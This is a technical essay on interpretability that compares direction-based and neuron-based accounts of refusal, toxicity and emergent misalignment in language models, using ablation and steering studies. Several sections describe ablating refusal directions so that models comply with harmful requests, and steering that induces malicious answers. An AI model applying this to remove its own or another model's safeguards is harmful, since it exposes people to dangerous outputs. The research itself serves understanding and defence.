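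*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference between features from structural interference, which occurs when related features share dimensions because of real structure in the data. In its stylised example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" share one subspace, and "heads" and "tails" share another at right angles to it. Ablating a direction leaves other features nearly unchanged only if their directions are nearly perpendicular to it. If two features' directions have a cosine of c, ablating one lowers the reading of the other by a fraction c², which is about 0.02% for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions but 25% for related features with a cosine of 0.5.

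### What remains after removing a direction

Jalal-Kamali's August 2026 study of divergent response modes is among the clearer tests because it examines a behaviour the model shows without steering. Across both halves of the data, ablating the fitted direction cut clarifying questions from 44 to 14 in 100 requests, while ablating a random direction barely changed the number. Of the 44 requests that originally drew a question, 32 switched to an answer (14 in the first half and 18 in the second) and 12 did not. Only two requests switched from an answer to a question, both in the first half.

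Part of this remainder may be estimation error. The directions that Jalal-Kamali computed from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. If both are noisy versions of one true direction, with independent errors, each has a cosine of about √0.82 = 0.91 with it, and ablating either leaves about 18% of the true projection in place. Some requests may also be so unclear that the model would ask about them anyway. The behaviour may equally depend on a second direction, or on something that no single direction captures. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction carries most but not all of the behaviour, and the data support no stronger conclusion. The study ablated no neurons, so the surviving cases are not evidence that the behaviour sits in particular neurons.

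A direction fitted by ridge regression separated the held-out requests about as well as the mean difference did, but its versions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29. Quite different directions can separate the same examples, so researchers can't tell from good separation alone which one the model uses.

### From one refusal direction to several

Research on refusal did much to make the geometric account prominent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a single direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

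"Single" has turned out to be too strong. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that influence refusal, and found what they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the b's are perpendicular basis vectors. With two basis vectors, it is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight would work against refusal. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, although control became less reliable as the dimension rose. The direction from 2024 would then be one of infinitely many that work.

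These directions might still all act on one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Subtracting one direction leaves a perpendicular one unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers are nonlinear, so the subtraction can affect the other direction there. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, under which ablating one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. Several refusal directions met this condition, and ablating them together had more effect than ablating one, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

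In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals of requests beyond a model's abilities and refusals of questions too incomplete to answer. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding almost any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, both when it should and when it should not. The choice of direction instead changed how the model refused, such as with a moral objection, a legal warning or a statement that it has no body.

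A shared component would explain the similarity. Suppose each category's direction combines a common part with a part of its own, and all these parts are mutually perpendicular. A cosine of 0.5 between two categories then means that the common part has a weight of √0.5, or 0.71, in each, so steering along either direction pushes strongly along the common part. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders, with a core of features common to many categories and a long tail of specialised ones. Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

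Five dimensions are still very few in a residual stream with thousands, and none of this places refusal in particular neurons. But allowing more dimensions makes the account harder to refute, because a researcher can add another whenever an ablation is incomplete. Adding neurons creates the same problem, so researchers should fix the number in advance in either case.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

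Some concepts fit neither a single direction nor a cone. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop. One direction cannot describe a loop, because different points on the loop can have the same projection onto it. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle, for example, Tuesday and Sunday would have the same projection onto Monday's direction, since both are at the same angle from Monday.

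The researchers then moved the activation from one day to another, both in a straight line and along a smooth curve fitted through the averages. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle it sometimes went to words that are not days. This happens because the line can pass close to the centre, where no day stands out. On a perfect circle, the midpoint between Monday and Friday would be only 0.22 radii from the centre.

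To measure how unnatural the outputs became, Wurgaft and colleagues added up their distance from the nearest output on a second curve, fitted to the model's ordinary answers. The distance between two probability distributions p and q was

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when they are identical. The total for weekdays was 0.93 with the straight line and 0.34 with the curve, and for people's ages it was 13.49 and 5.21. Averaged over four tasks, the curved path was 2.8 times better. The researchers also ran the search backwards, looking for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural path, and the activations they found traced a curve close to the fitted one.

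It is uncertain how far this matters for toxicity or sycophancy. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts with a known order, and their language tasks included neither behaviour. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, acknowledges in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that straight-line steering succeeds when the concept lies on a straight line. That may well be the case for a behaviour that a response simply shows more or less of. The results therefore narrow the claim that behaviours are directions, but they do so by replacing the direction with another geometric object, a manifold.

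### Personas and emergent misalignment

Directions have also become a leading explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarises two proposals from 2025. Chen and colleagues computed "persona vectors" from the difference between a model's activations under an evil and a kind system prompt. Steering along such a vector strengthens or weakens the trait. They proposed that narrow fine-tuning shifts the model's persona broadly enough to account for the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues instead took a mean difference within the misaligned models. Adding the resulting direction induced misalignment, and ablating it reduced misalignment. Directions from models with different training data mostly had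 cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other, and one model's direction also suppressed misalignment in others.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and looked for the features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 1,000 candidates, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment under steering. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of responses were incoherent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain these effects.

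Here too there was more than one direction. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and they have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors.

Li and colleagues dispute that misalignment has a common direction at all. They observed that the datasets behind the earlier agreement all consisted of people asking for advice. In Olmo 3.1 32B, directions from medical and from financial advice had a mean cosine of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. They then ablated each of two directions in the model trained on bad medical advice:

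| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

The first two rows support the geometric account for this one model. The third is hard to explain by subtraction alone, because removing a nearly perpendicular direction should barely change the projection onto the model's own direction. The increase presumably arises in later layers, similar to the way perpendicular refusal directions affected each other.

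This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on insecure code. The two groups used different models and methods, and a mean difference picks up the training data's content and also its format, which an autoencoder feature may avoid. Li and colleagues propose an alternative that is also geometric. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's activation space predicted how evil the answer would be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

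Similarity between directions is a poor guide to what they do. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines directions meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what drives its answer. In one model, directions from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, yet steering with them had no effect on behaviour. In another, a direction unlike all the others still worked on a dataset it did not come from.

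### What writes the direction?

The main objection to the geometric account is that it describes an effect without explaining its cause. Any two sets of activations with different averages have a mean difference. If removing that difference changes the behaviour, the behaviour depends on it, but the experiment does not show which components computed it or from what. An intervention on a subspace can even work through a normally inactive pathway, an effect called the subspace patching illusion. Wang and colleagues concede that understanding how their features interact to drive behaviour may require circuit-level investigation.

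Defenders can answer that the direction makes it possible to find the causes. A response of several sentences has no single correct token to score a neuron against, but every component's output can be projected onto the direction. *SWEET* (2026) calculates this projection for attention heads as well as neurons, and it is positive for those that write along the direction and negative for those that write against it. Activation alone would be misleading because, as *RACE* (2026) points out, a neuron can fire strongly and still add little to a block's overall output if other neurons cancel most of what it writes.

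Researchers can also use the direction to check a proposed list of neurons. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026), a study of Arabic dialects, projects a steering direction onto the space spanned by the selected neurons' value vectors. If little of the direction lies in that space, no rescaling of those neurons can reproduce it. Finding most of the direction there is less informative, because the value vectors of a large enough set of neurons span every possible direction.

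A better reply would show that the neurons writing the direction change while the direction and the behaviour stay the same. Two findings about refusal come close. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal directions from instruction-tuned models transferred to base models. Herring and colleagues found mostly different refusal neurons in the base and instruct models they compared. If both findings held for the same pair of models, the direction would have persisted while most of the refusal neurons changed. But the findings come from separate studies, and it is still unknown whether those neurons write the direction.

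When researchers have used a direction to look for its writers, they have sometimes found a few prominent ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and computed a misalignment direction for each version. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation moved towards the direction. Out of 368 heads, three were among the top five in all three versions. Giving each version's top five heads their original outputs again reduced misaligned answers much more than doing the same to random heads in the same layers:

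| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The percentages are rough because they come from only nine prompts. The researchers used the direction to find the heads, which supports the geometric reply, and a handful of heads mattered a great deal, which supports the anatomical account. But the heads wrote only part of the direction. Copying all five into the original model reproduced about 22% of the shift towards the direction for the medical version, 48% for the financial one and 52% for the sports one. The rest came from other components, including the MLP neurons, which Haseeb and Tahir did not trace.

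## How many neurons it takes to write a direction

Researchers can measure how much each neuron adds to a direction by projecting the neuron's output onto it, as Haseeb and Tahir did with attention heads. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts then becomes a question of how many neurons write to the direction. The measurements also let researchers calculate in advance how much of the projection should disappear when they delete any given set of neurons.

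### From activations to contributions

An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' activations times their value vectors, so its projection onto a direction d is exactly the sum of their contributions cᵢ:

MLP(x)·d = Σᵢ mᵢ(vᵢ·d) = Σᵢ cᵢ, with cᵢ = mᵢ(vᵢ·d).

The stream as a whole also contains each token's initial vector e and the outputs of the attention heads. Leaving out constant terms, the projection at any point is

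h·d = e·d + Σⱼ oⱼ·d + Σᵢ cᵢ,

where oⱼ is the output of head j and the sums run over all layers so far. Unlike a neuron, a head can write in many directions, so it may add to d on one prompt and not on another. Heads can supply a large share, as they did for emergent misalignment. If heads and the initial vector provide 4 units of a projection of 10, all the neurons together account for only 6.

For any proposed set S of neurons, zero ablation should lower the projection by the sum of cᵢ over S. Mean ablation should lower it by the sum of (mᵢ − m̄ᵢ)(vᵢ·d) over S, where m̄ᵢ is the neuron's average activation. These predictions are exact within one block, because the neurons work in parallel on the same input. Across blocks they are approximate, because ablating an early neuron changes the input to later neurons and heads, which may then write more or less along d.

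### Three ways to reach a projection of 10

Suppose that neurons write the whole of a projection of 10. They could do so in very different ways:

| Case | Contributions | Neurons deleted | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 20 neurons give 0.4 each, 9,980 others share 2 | The 20 large ones | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Even | 10,000 neurons give 0.001 each | Any 20 | 0.02 of 10, or 0.2% |
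| Cancelling | Positive contributions of 110, negative ones of 100 | 20 that give 0.5 each | 10 of 10, or 100% |

If the anatomical account is right, we should see something like the concentrated case. Arora and colleagues found roughly 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, which suggests that this case occurs. In the even case, directional ablation would remove all 10 units, but deleting 20 neurons would have no noticeable effect.

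When contributions cancel, the percentage of the net projection removed by ablation can wrongly suggest that a behaviour sits in a few neurons. In the cancelling case, deleting 20 neurons removes the entire projection, although they do only 10/110, or 9%, of the positive writing. Deleting any other 20 neurons that give 0.5 each would have the same effect, and deleting 40 should reduce the projection by 200%, to −10. Researchers should therefore report the positive and negative totals separately.

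A single number can summarise how concentrated the writing is. The effective number of neurons is

N = (Σ|cᵢ|)² / Σcᵢ².

If k neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, N equals k. In the concentrated case, N is 10² / (20 × 0.4²) = 100/3.2, or about 31. N exceeds 20 because the other 9,980 neurons add 2 units to the sum in the numerator but almost nothing to the sum of squares in the denominator. In the even case, N is 100/0.01 = 10,000.

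In the cancelling case, N depends on the sizes of the individual contributions. If 220 of them are 0.5 and 200 are −0.5, N is 210²/105 = 420. Without the absolute values, the formula would give 10²/105 = 0.95, less than one neuron.

N also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before counting neurons. Suppose 20 neurons write 0.5 each on every prompt, but they are a different 20 on each of 100 prompts. On any one prompt, N is 20. If the researchers average the contributions over all the prompts first, they get 2,000 neurons with 0.005 each, and N is 2,000. Both figures are correct, but the first counts the neurons used on one prompt and the second counts those used across all 100. Deleting the 20 neurons used on one prompt would remove the whole contribution on that prompt, but only 1% on average over the 100 prompts.

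### A few toxic neurons

Researchers have examined these numbers most fully for toxicity. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

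To find a direction for toxicity, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, on more than 500,000 online comments. The probe distinguished toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy. The researchers then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with the probe's direction. Many of these value vectors promote swear words or insults. Subtracting a multiple of one of them from the final residual stream lowered the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

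DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons' activations did fall. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the capacity for toxicity in place and moves the residual stream away from the inputs that trigger it. To check this, they multiplied the input patterns of seven toxic neurons by ten so that the neurons would fire more easily, and the score returned to 0.458.

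In Lee and colleagues' explanation, DPO damps the few neurons that write toxicity through a shift spread over thousands of value vectors in earlier layers. Descriptions of this work often mention the damping but leave out the source of the shift. Most of the neurons in those earlier layers are inactive on the prompts in question, but GPT-2's nonlinearity gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. If such a neuron has an activation of −0.05 and training moves its value vector by −0.01 along some direction, the neuron's output moves by +0.0005 along that direction. Two thousand neurons like this would together move the output by a full unit.

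The experiment with seven neurons shows that strongly amplifying them is enough to bring toxicity back, but not that damping them caused the original reduction.

### Patching 256 neurons

Yang and colleagues tested that second claim in GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They trained a toxicity probe for each model and selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with it. They then set these neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, changing nothing else. If DPO reduces toxicity by damping toxic neurons, the patched model should become about as non-toxic as the DPO-trained one.

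The patch reproduced only part of DPO's reduction in toxicity: 23.9% in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching a smaller set, limited to neurons that visibly promote toxic words, reproduced less in every model. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the work, measured contributions instead of toxicity scores and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to deactivated toxic neurons.

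These results are strong evidence against the simple story, but weaker evidence against small sets of neurons in general. Yang and colleagues chose the 256 neurons by alignment, not by contribution. In GPT-2 Medium, most of the 100 best-aligned neurons had weakly negative average activations both before and after DPO. A toxic value vector with a negative activation writes slightly against toxicity, so DPO had little toxic writing to remove from those neurons. A fairer test of the anatomical account would patch the 256 neurons whose contributions changed the most, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

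### Half of all neurons

Yang and colleagues did calculate how much every neuron's contribution changed:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO)·d.

A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron writes less toxicity after training, or more against it. Between 52 and 58% of the neurons in each model had a positive Δᵢ. The researchers sorted them into four groups by the signs of their alignment and their original activation. The numbers below are invented to show why all four lower the projection:

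| Group | vᵢ·d | Activation, before → after | Contribution, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.19 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative activation | 0.5 | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −0.5 | 0.40 → 0.42 | −0.20 → −0.21 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

Each of these neurons lowers the projection by 0.01. The explanation that toxic neurons are damped covers only the neurons in the top row. An anti-toxic neuron also writes toxicity when its activation is negative, because two negatives multiply to a positive. A search for only toxic value vectors would miss it.

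The four groups together contain about 57,500 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, 124,000 in Gemma and nearly 240,000 each in Llama and Mistral. In Llama, each group makes up about a quarter of the total. In GPT-2 Medium, 90% of the neurons in the four groups have negative activations, similar to the model as a whole, where 87% of neurons are negative on average.

The researchers then patched the groups into the original models, adding one group at a time. As a share of DPO's reduction in toxicity, the results were:

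| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 best aligned | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Patching all four groups had a larger effect than DPO in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, nearly the same effect in Gemma and a smaller one in Llama. The effect may have been smaller in Llama because the patch didn't change attention heads, or because it used average activations, while the trained model's activations vary from token to token. The patched models also wrote slightly worse text. In Llama, overlap with real Wikipedia continuations (an F1 score) fell from 0.225 to 0.207, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

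The researchers chose the neurons in the bottom row because their contributions had moved in the right direction, so the result doesn't prove that half the network carries the behaviour. If training changed the contributions of 10,000 neurons by 0.001 each, up or down at random, the net change would typically be around 0.1. But the half that happened to go down would have removed about 5 units, so patching only that half would reduce the projection by some 50 times the net change from training. This selection effect must be part of the explanation here. Yang and colleagues describe the activation shifts as largely random, and they found almost no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe. When they patched only the neurons that had moved the wrong way, toxicity rose in all four models, including from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium.

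Their second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the trained model. They took the 55% of neurons that aligned best, positively or negatively, with the toxicity direction, and moved each activation up or down by 1%, whichever lowered the projection. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and beat it in the other three models, though F1 again fell somewhat. Very small changes to about half of the neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, whether or not DPO works that way.

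The size of this effect suggests a good deal of cancellation in real models. Adjusting every activation by 1% in the favourable direction lowers the projection by 1% of Σ|cᵢ|. That is 0.1 of the 10 units in the even case above, but 2.1 units (1% of 210), or about a fifth of the projection, in the cancelling case. The effect could also come from later layers amplifying a small initial change, and Yang and colleagues do not report the totals needed to distinguish the two explanations.

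The table also shows that the toxicity of the text clearly does not change linearly with the neurons' summed contributions to the projection. In Mistral, about 71,000 toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations, each chosen because it lowered the projection, accounted for 2% of DPO's effect, while the 256 best-aligned neurons accounted for 16%. In Llama, the four groups contribute roughly equally to the change in projection, but as the researchers added them, toxicity fell by 3, 9, 29 and 44% of DPO's effect. Self-repair or a threshold could produce this pattern.

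One direction may also be too few to represent toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, three perpendicular directions extracted from the value vectors of toxic neurons correspond roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual language. About 75% of all value vectors aligned positively with at least one of the three and negatively with another. A neuron can therefore be toxic-aligned for one kind of toxicity and anti-toxic for another, so the number of neurons in each group depends on which direction is used.

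### When the sum predicts the ablation

For other behaviours, summing neurons' contributions has predicted the effect of ablating them well. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) summed the contributions of a small set of neurons along a direction that tracks refusal, then ablated the neurons and measured how far the projection onto that direction fell. Across 16 prompts in one model, the average prediction was within 4% of the measured effect, and the two had a correlation of 0.97. Ablating random neurons had hardly any effect. In a second model, the measured effect was 11 to 37% larger than predicted.

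Together with the toxicity results, this shows that the identity can be a good guide to how ablation changes the projection, even across layers. Predicting behaviour is harder. On a larger set of requests, ablation in the first model mostly changed the wording of refusals and almost never led to harmful compliance.

Liu and colleagues also tested additivity directly, by ablating pairs of neurons and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In the first model, the two differed by 2.2% on average. But they acknowledge that they could only run this test on neurons whose individual effects were large enough to measure. When thousands of neurons each have a very small effect, the individual effects can't be distinguished from noise, so the method is best supported for behaviours concentrated in relatively few neurons.

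Some behaviours seem to be concentrated in fewer neurons than others. Liu and colleagues examined eight behaviours in one model and found that ablating the highest-scoring neurons affected only refusal and sycophancy. The six unaffected behaviours included factual recall, arithmetic and the choice between English and Chinese. The top neurons for those six reacted strongly to changes in the input, but their value vectors hardly pointed along the behaviour's direction, so they contributed little to it.

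*SWEET* offers a case between the extremes. Its authors wanted to stop reasoning models from using irrelevant facts in maths problems. They found a direction for this habit, ranked the neurons with positive contributions to it and edited the value vectors of the top ones:

v′ = v − (v·d)d.

The edit removes a neuron's contribution to the direction on every input and leaves the rest of its output unchanged, which makes it a cleaner test than silencing the neuron. Averaged over five models, editing the top 0.01 to 0.25% of these neurons left accuracy about 6 to 7 percentage points below each model's best setting. The gap was 1.7 points when editing 5% of them, 0.8 when editing 25% and 2.3 when editing all of them. For a second direction, which captures broader changes over a whole response, editing 5% worked best. With 100 questions per condition, differences of a point or two mean little,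 but editing thousands of neurons was fairly consistently better than editing a few dozen.

### Large contributions and large effects

The neurons that write most of a direction may not be the ones that matter most for the behaviour, though the argument so far has assumed they are. Hawes and Nolan (2026) give a reason to doubt that assumption in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. They studied recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. The main network had 512 neurons and controlled a simulated agent on a track. To earn a reward, the agent had to stop in a certain zone, often with only its own speed to guide it.

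The network's activity mostly varied along a few dimensions, and the two largest traced a loop that matched the agent's position. When the researchers held both at their values for a place far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they used the values for a place at or just before the reward zone, it stopped everywhere on the track. So far, the geometric account would predict these results.

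The researchers then silenced each neuron's output to the rest of the recurrent network, one at a time, and recorded how far the preferred stopping place moved. Neurons with similar loadings, meaning similar weights in one of the main dimensions, often had very different effects. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the neurons shifted the stopping place predictably when the researchers chose them by their effect on behaviour, but choosing them by loading required larger groups.

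The comparison somewhat favours choosing neurons by effect, because that ranking already comes from silencing neurons and measuring where the agent stops. Loading is also closer to alignment than to contribution, because it leaves out how active the neuron is. But a neuron in this network can influence behaviour by other routes. Hawes and Nolan found that many weak patterns of connections, outside the two that produce the main dimensions, correct errors in the estimate of position. Holding the sixth largest dimension at zero reduced performance on trials without a cue by 93%, although that dimension explained only 4.1% of the variance in activity.

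A network of 512 neurons with no residual stream only loosely resembles a transformer, but the warning still applies because a language model's neurons also write in directions other than d. Even when a high N shows that many neurons write d, some of them may influence the behaviour far more than their contributions to d suggest.

### Measuring the number for a given behaviour

To answer this question for one behaviour, researchers would first have to confirm that directional ablation weakens the behaviour. They could then calculate how much each neuron and attention head contributes to the direction on prompts that elicit the behaviour, and subtract its contribution on matched prompts that do not. A neuron that contributes the same amount in both cases cannot explain the difference. They should report the positive and negative totals, the share from attention heads, and N both for single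 prompts and for the average.

The decisive step is to predict the effect of ablation before measuring it. Using half of the prompts, the researchers rank neurons by contribution, fix the size of the set and calculate the expected drop. They then ablate the set on the other half and measure the projection and the behaviour separately. As a control, they ablate the same number of random neurons from the same layers. If a few hundred neurons make most of the positive contribution to the direction, and ablating them removes most of the behaviour on new prompts, the anatomical account is right about that behaviour. If writing the direction takes tens of thousands of neurons, and ablating the top few hundred removes only the small share predicted while directional ablation still works, the geometric account is right.

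Much of this work is already done for toxicity. Yang and colleagues have measured how much every neuron's contribution changed in four models. They or others could patch the top 256 neurons by that measure, then the top 2,560 and so on, to see how many are needed to match the effect of DPO.

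## What a failed ablation prediction shows

Most neuron ablations test a simple prediction: a small set of neurons carries the behaviour, so deleting the set will remove it. When the effect is much smaller than predicted, as it was for the 256 toxic neurons that Yang and colleagues patched, it is tempting to conclude that no small set carries the behaviour. But the prediction also depends on five other assumptions:

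- The researchers chose the right neurons.
- No other components can do the same job.
- Later components do not make up for the loss.
- The replacement value removes what the neurons contributed.
- The measure of the behaviour can register a partial loss.

A null result, in which the intervention changes little, shows that at least one of the six claims is false, but not which one. Suppose each of the five assumptions independently has a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, so even if a small set of neurons does carry the behaviour, the experiment has a 41% chance of failing. But researchers can often find out why a prediction failed by testing each assumption separately.

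### The wrong neurons

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, checked seven methods of ranking neurons by importance. By "neuron" they mean a row of a weight matrix, which produces one output number, so their units include parts of attention blocks. They deleted the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest and measured the model's perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction of text and rises as predictions get worse. If a ranking is right, deleting its lowest rows should do little damage. They also checked how closely a ranking computed from 8 text samples matched one computed from 128. Four of the methods gave these results in Llama 3.1 8B:

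| Ranking method | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after deleting the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP (the method on which RelP builds) | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most consistent methods were by far the worst at finding rows that the model could do without. A method that returns the same list every time may be wrong in the same way each time.

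Eswar and colleagues then used the rankings to add refusal to models by deleting rows that favour compliance. Deleting rows chosen by Integrated Gradients or LRP made models refuse more harmful requests. Deleting rows chosen by average activation, which they tried on only one model, made it refuse fewer. If they had tried only average activation, they might have concluded that no small set of rows could produce refusal. As a control in the same model, they deleted equal numbers of random rows from the same layers. Refusal rates were 46 to 77 percentage points lower than with the rows chosen by LRP, so finding the right layers was not enough. Whether Integrated Gradients or LRP worked better varied by model.

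Researchers therefore need to check the ranking method before treating a null result as evidence. They can separately delete neurons from the top of the list, from the bottom and at random, and see whether deleting the top neurons does the most damage and deleting the bottom ones does the least.

### Spare copies

Integrated Gradients and LRP both worked, but of all the rows that either method put in its top 1%, only 3 to 6% appeared on both lists. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, with many sets of rows each sufficient to produce it. They don't claim that any set is necessary. Deleting rows to add refusal also differs from deleting rows to remove it, so the result shows that several edits work, but not necessarily that the model holds several copies of one mechanism.

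A researcher who deletes redundant components one at a time may conclude that none of them matters. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated attention blocks in an image classifier that also uses Mamba blocks, which mix information in a different way. Removing one of the six attention blocks in the smallest version lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, which adds up to about 3 points for all six, but removing all six together lowered it by 20.6 points.

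In a well-known example, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", helped by three attention heads called name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

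Testing every combination of components is impossible, since even 30 components have over a billion subsets. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a set S that researchers already think is important. In outline, they score every other component u by

growth(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S present.

In a made-up example, a backup has an effect of 0 while S is present and 0.5 once S is removed, so its effect grows by 0.5. An irrelevant component has an effect of 0 both times, and a component that always matters might have an effect of 0.5 both times, so neither effect grows. Gong and colleagues proved that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

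In GPT-2 small, the score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When researchers started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than guessing. The method therefore depends on which set researchers remove first, and it can't correct for starting with the wrong neurons.

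Group ablation can also mislead in the other direction. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, looked for units whose ablation turns right answers to arithmetic questions into wrong ones. Their units are coordinates of an MLP block's output, not neurons in the sense used here. Ablating all the units they found made at least 97.6% of the correct answers wrong. But ablating a single unit often flipped most of the answers that ablating its whole group did. A large group effect doesn't show that the effect is spread across the group's members. To find out, researchers have to ablate the group, each member alone, and the group without each member in turn.

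Experiments on directions can also be misread as evidence of redundancy. In a July 2026 experiment on a Llama model, the experimenter removed refusal directions at every layer, and then at every layer except the one that had seemed most important. Refusals of harmful requests almost disappeared both times, so the experimenter concluded that no single layer is necessary. But the result shows only that the intervention works without that layer. The residual stream carries a direction forward from layer to layer, so removing it later also removes whatever the spared layer wrote. To show redundancy, researchers would have to keep a single layer's contribution, remove the others, and find that refusal survives.

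### Repair by later components

Backup heads that become active only after an ablation are a case of self-repair as well as redundancy. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a token's score, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is the change in the score when researchers ablate the component and let the rest of the network respond. In a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, *The Hydra Effect* found that the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later components. After the ablation of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the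 loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the repaired amount as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the direct effect.

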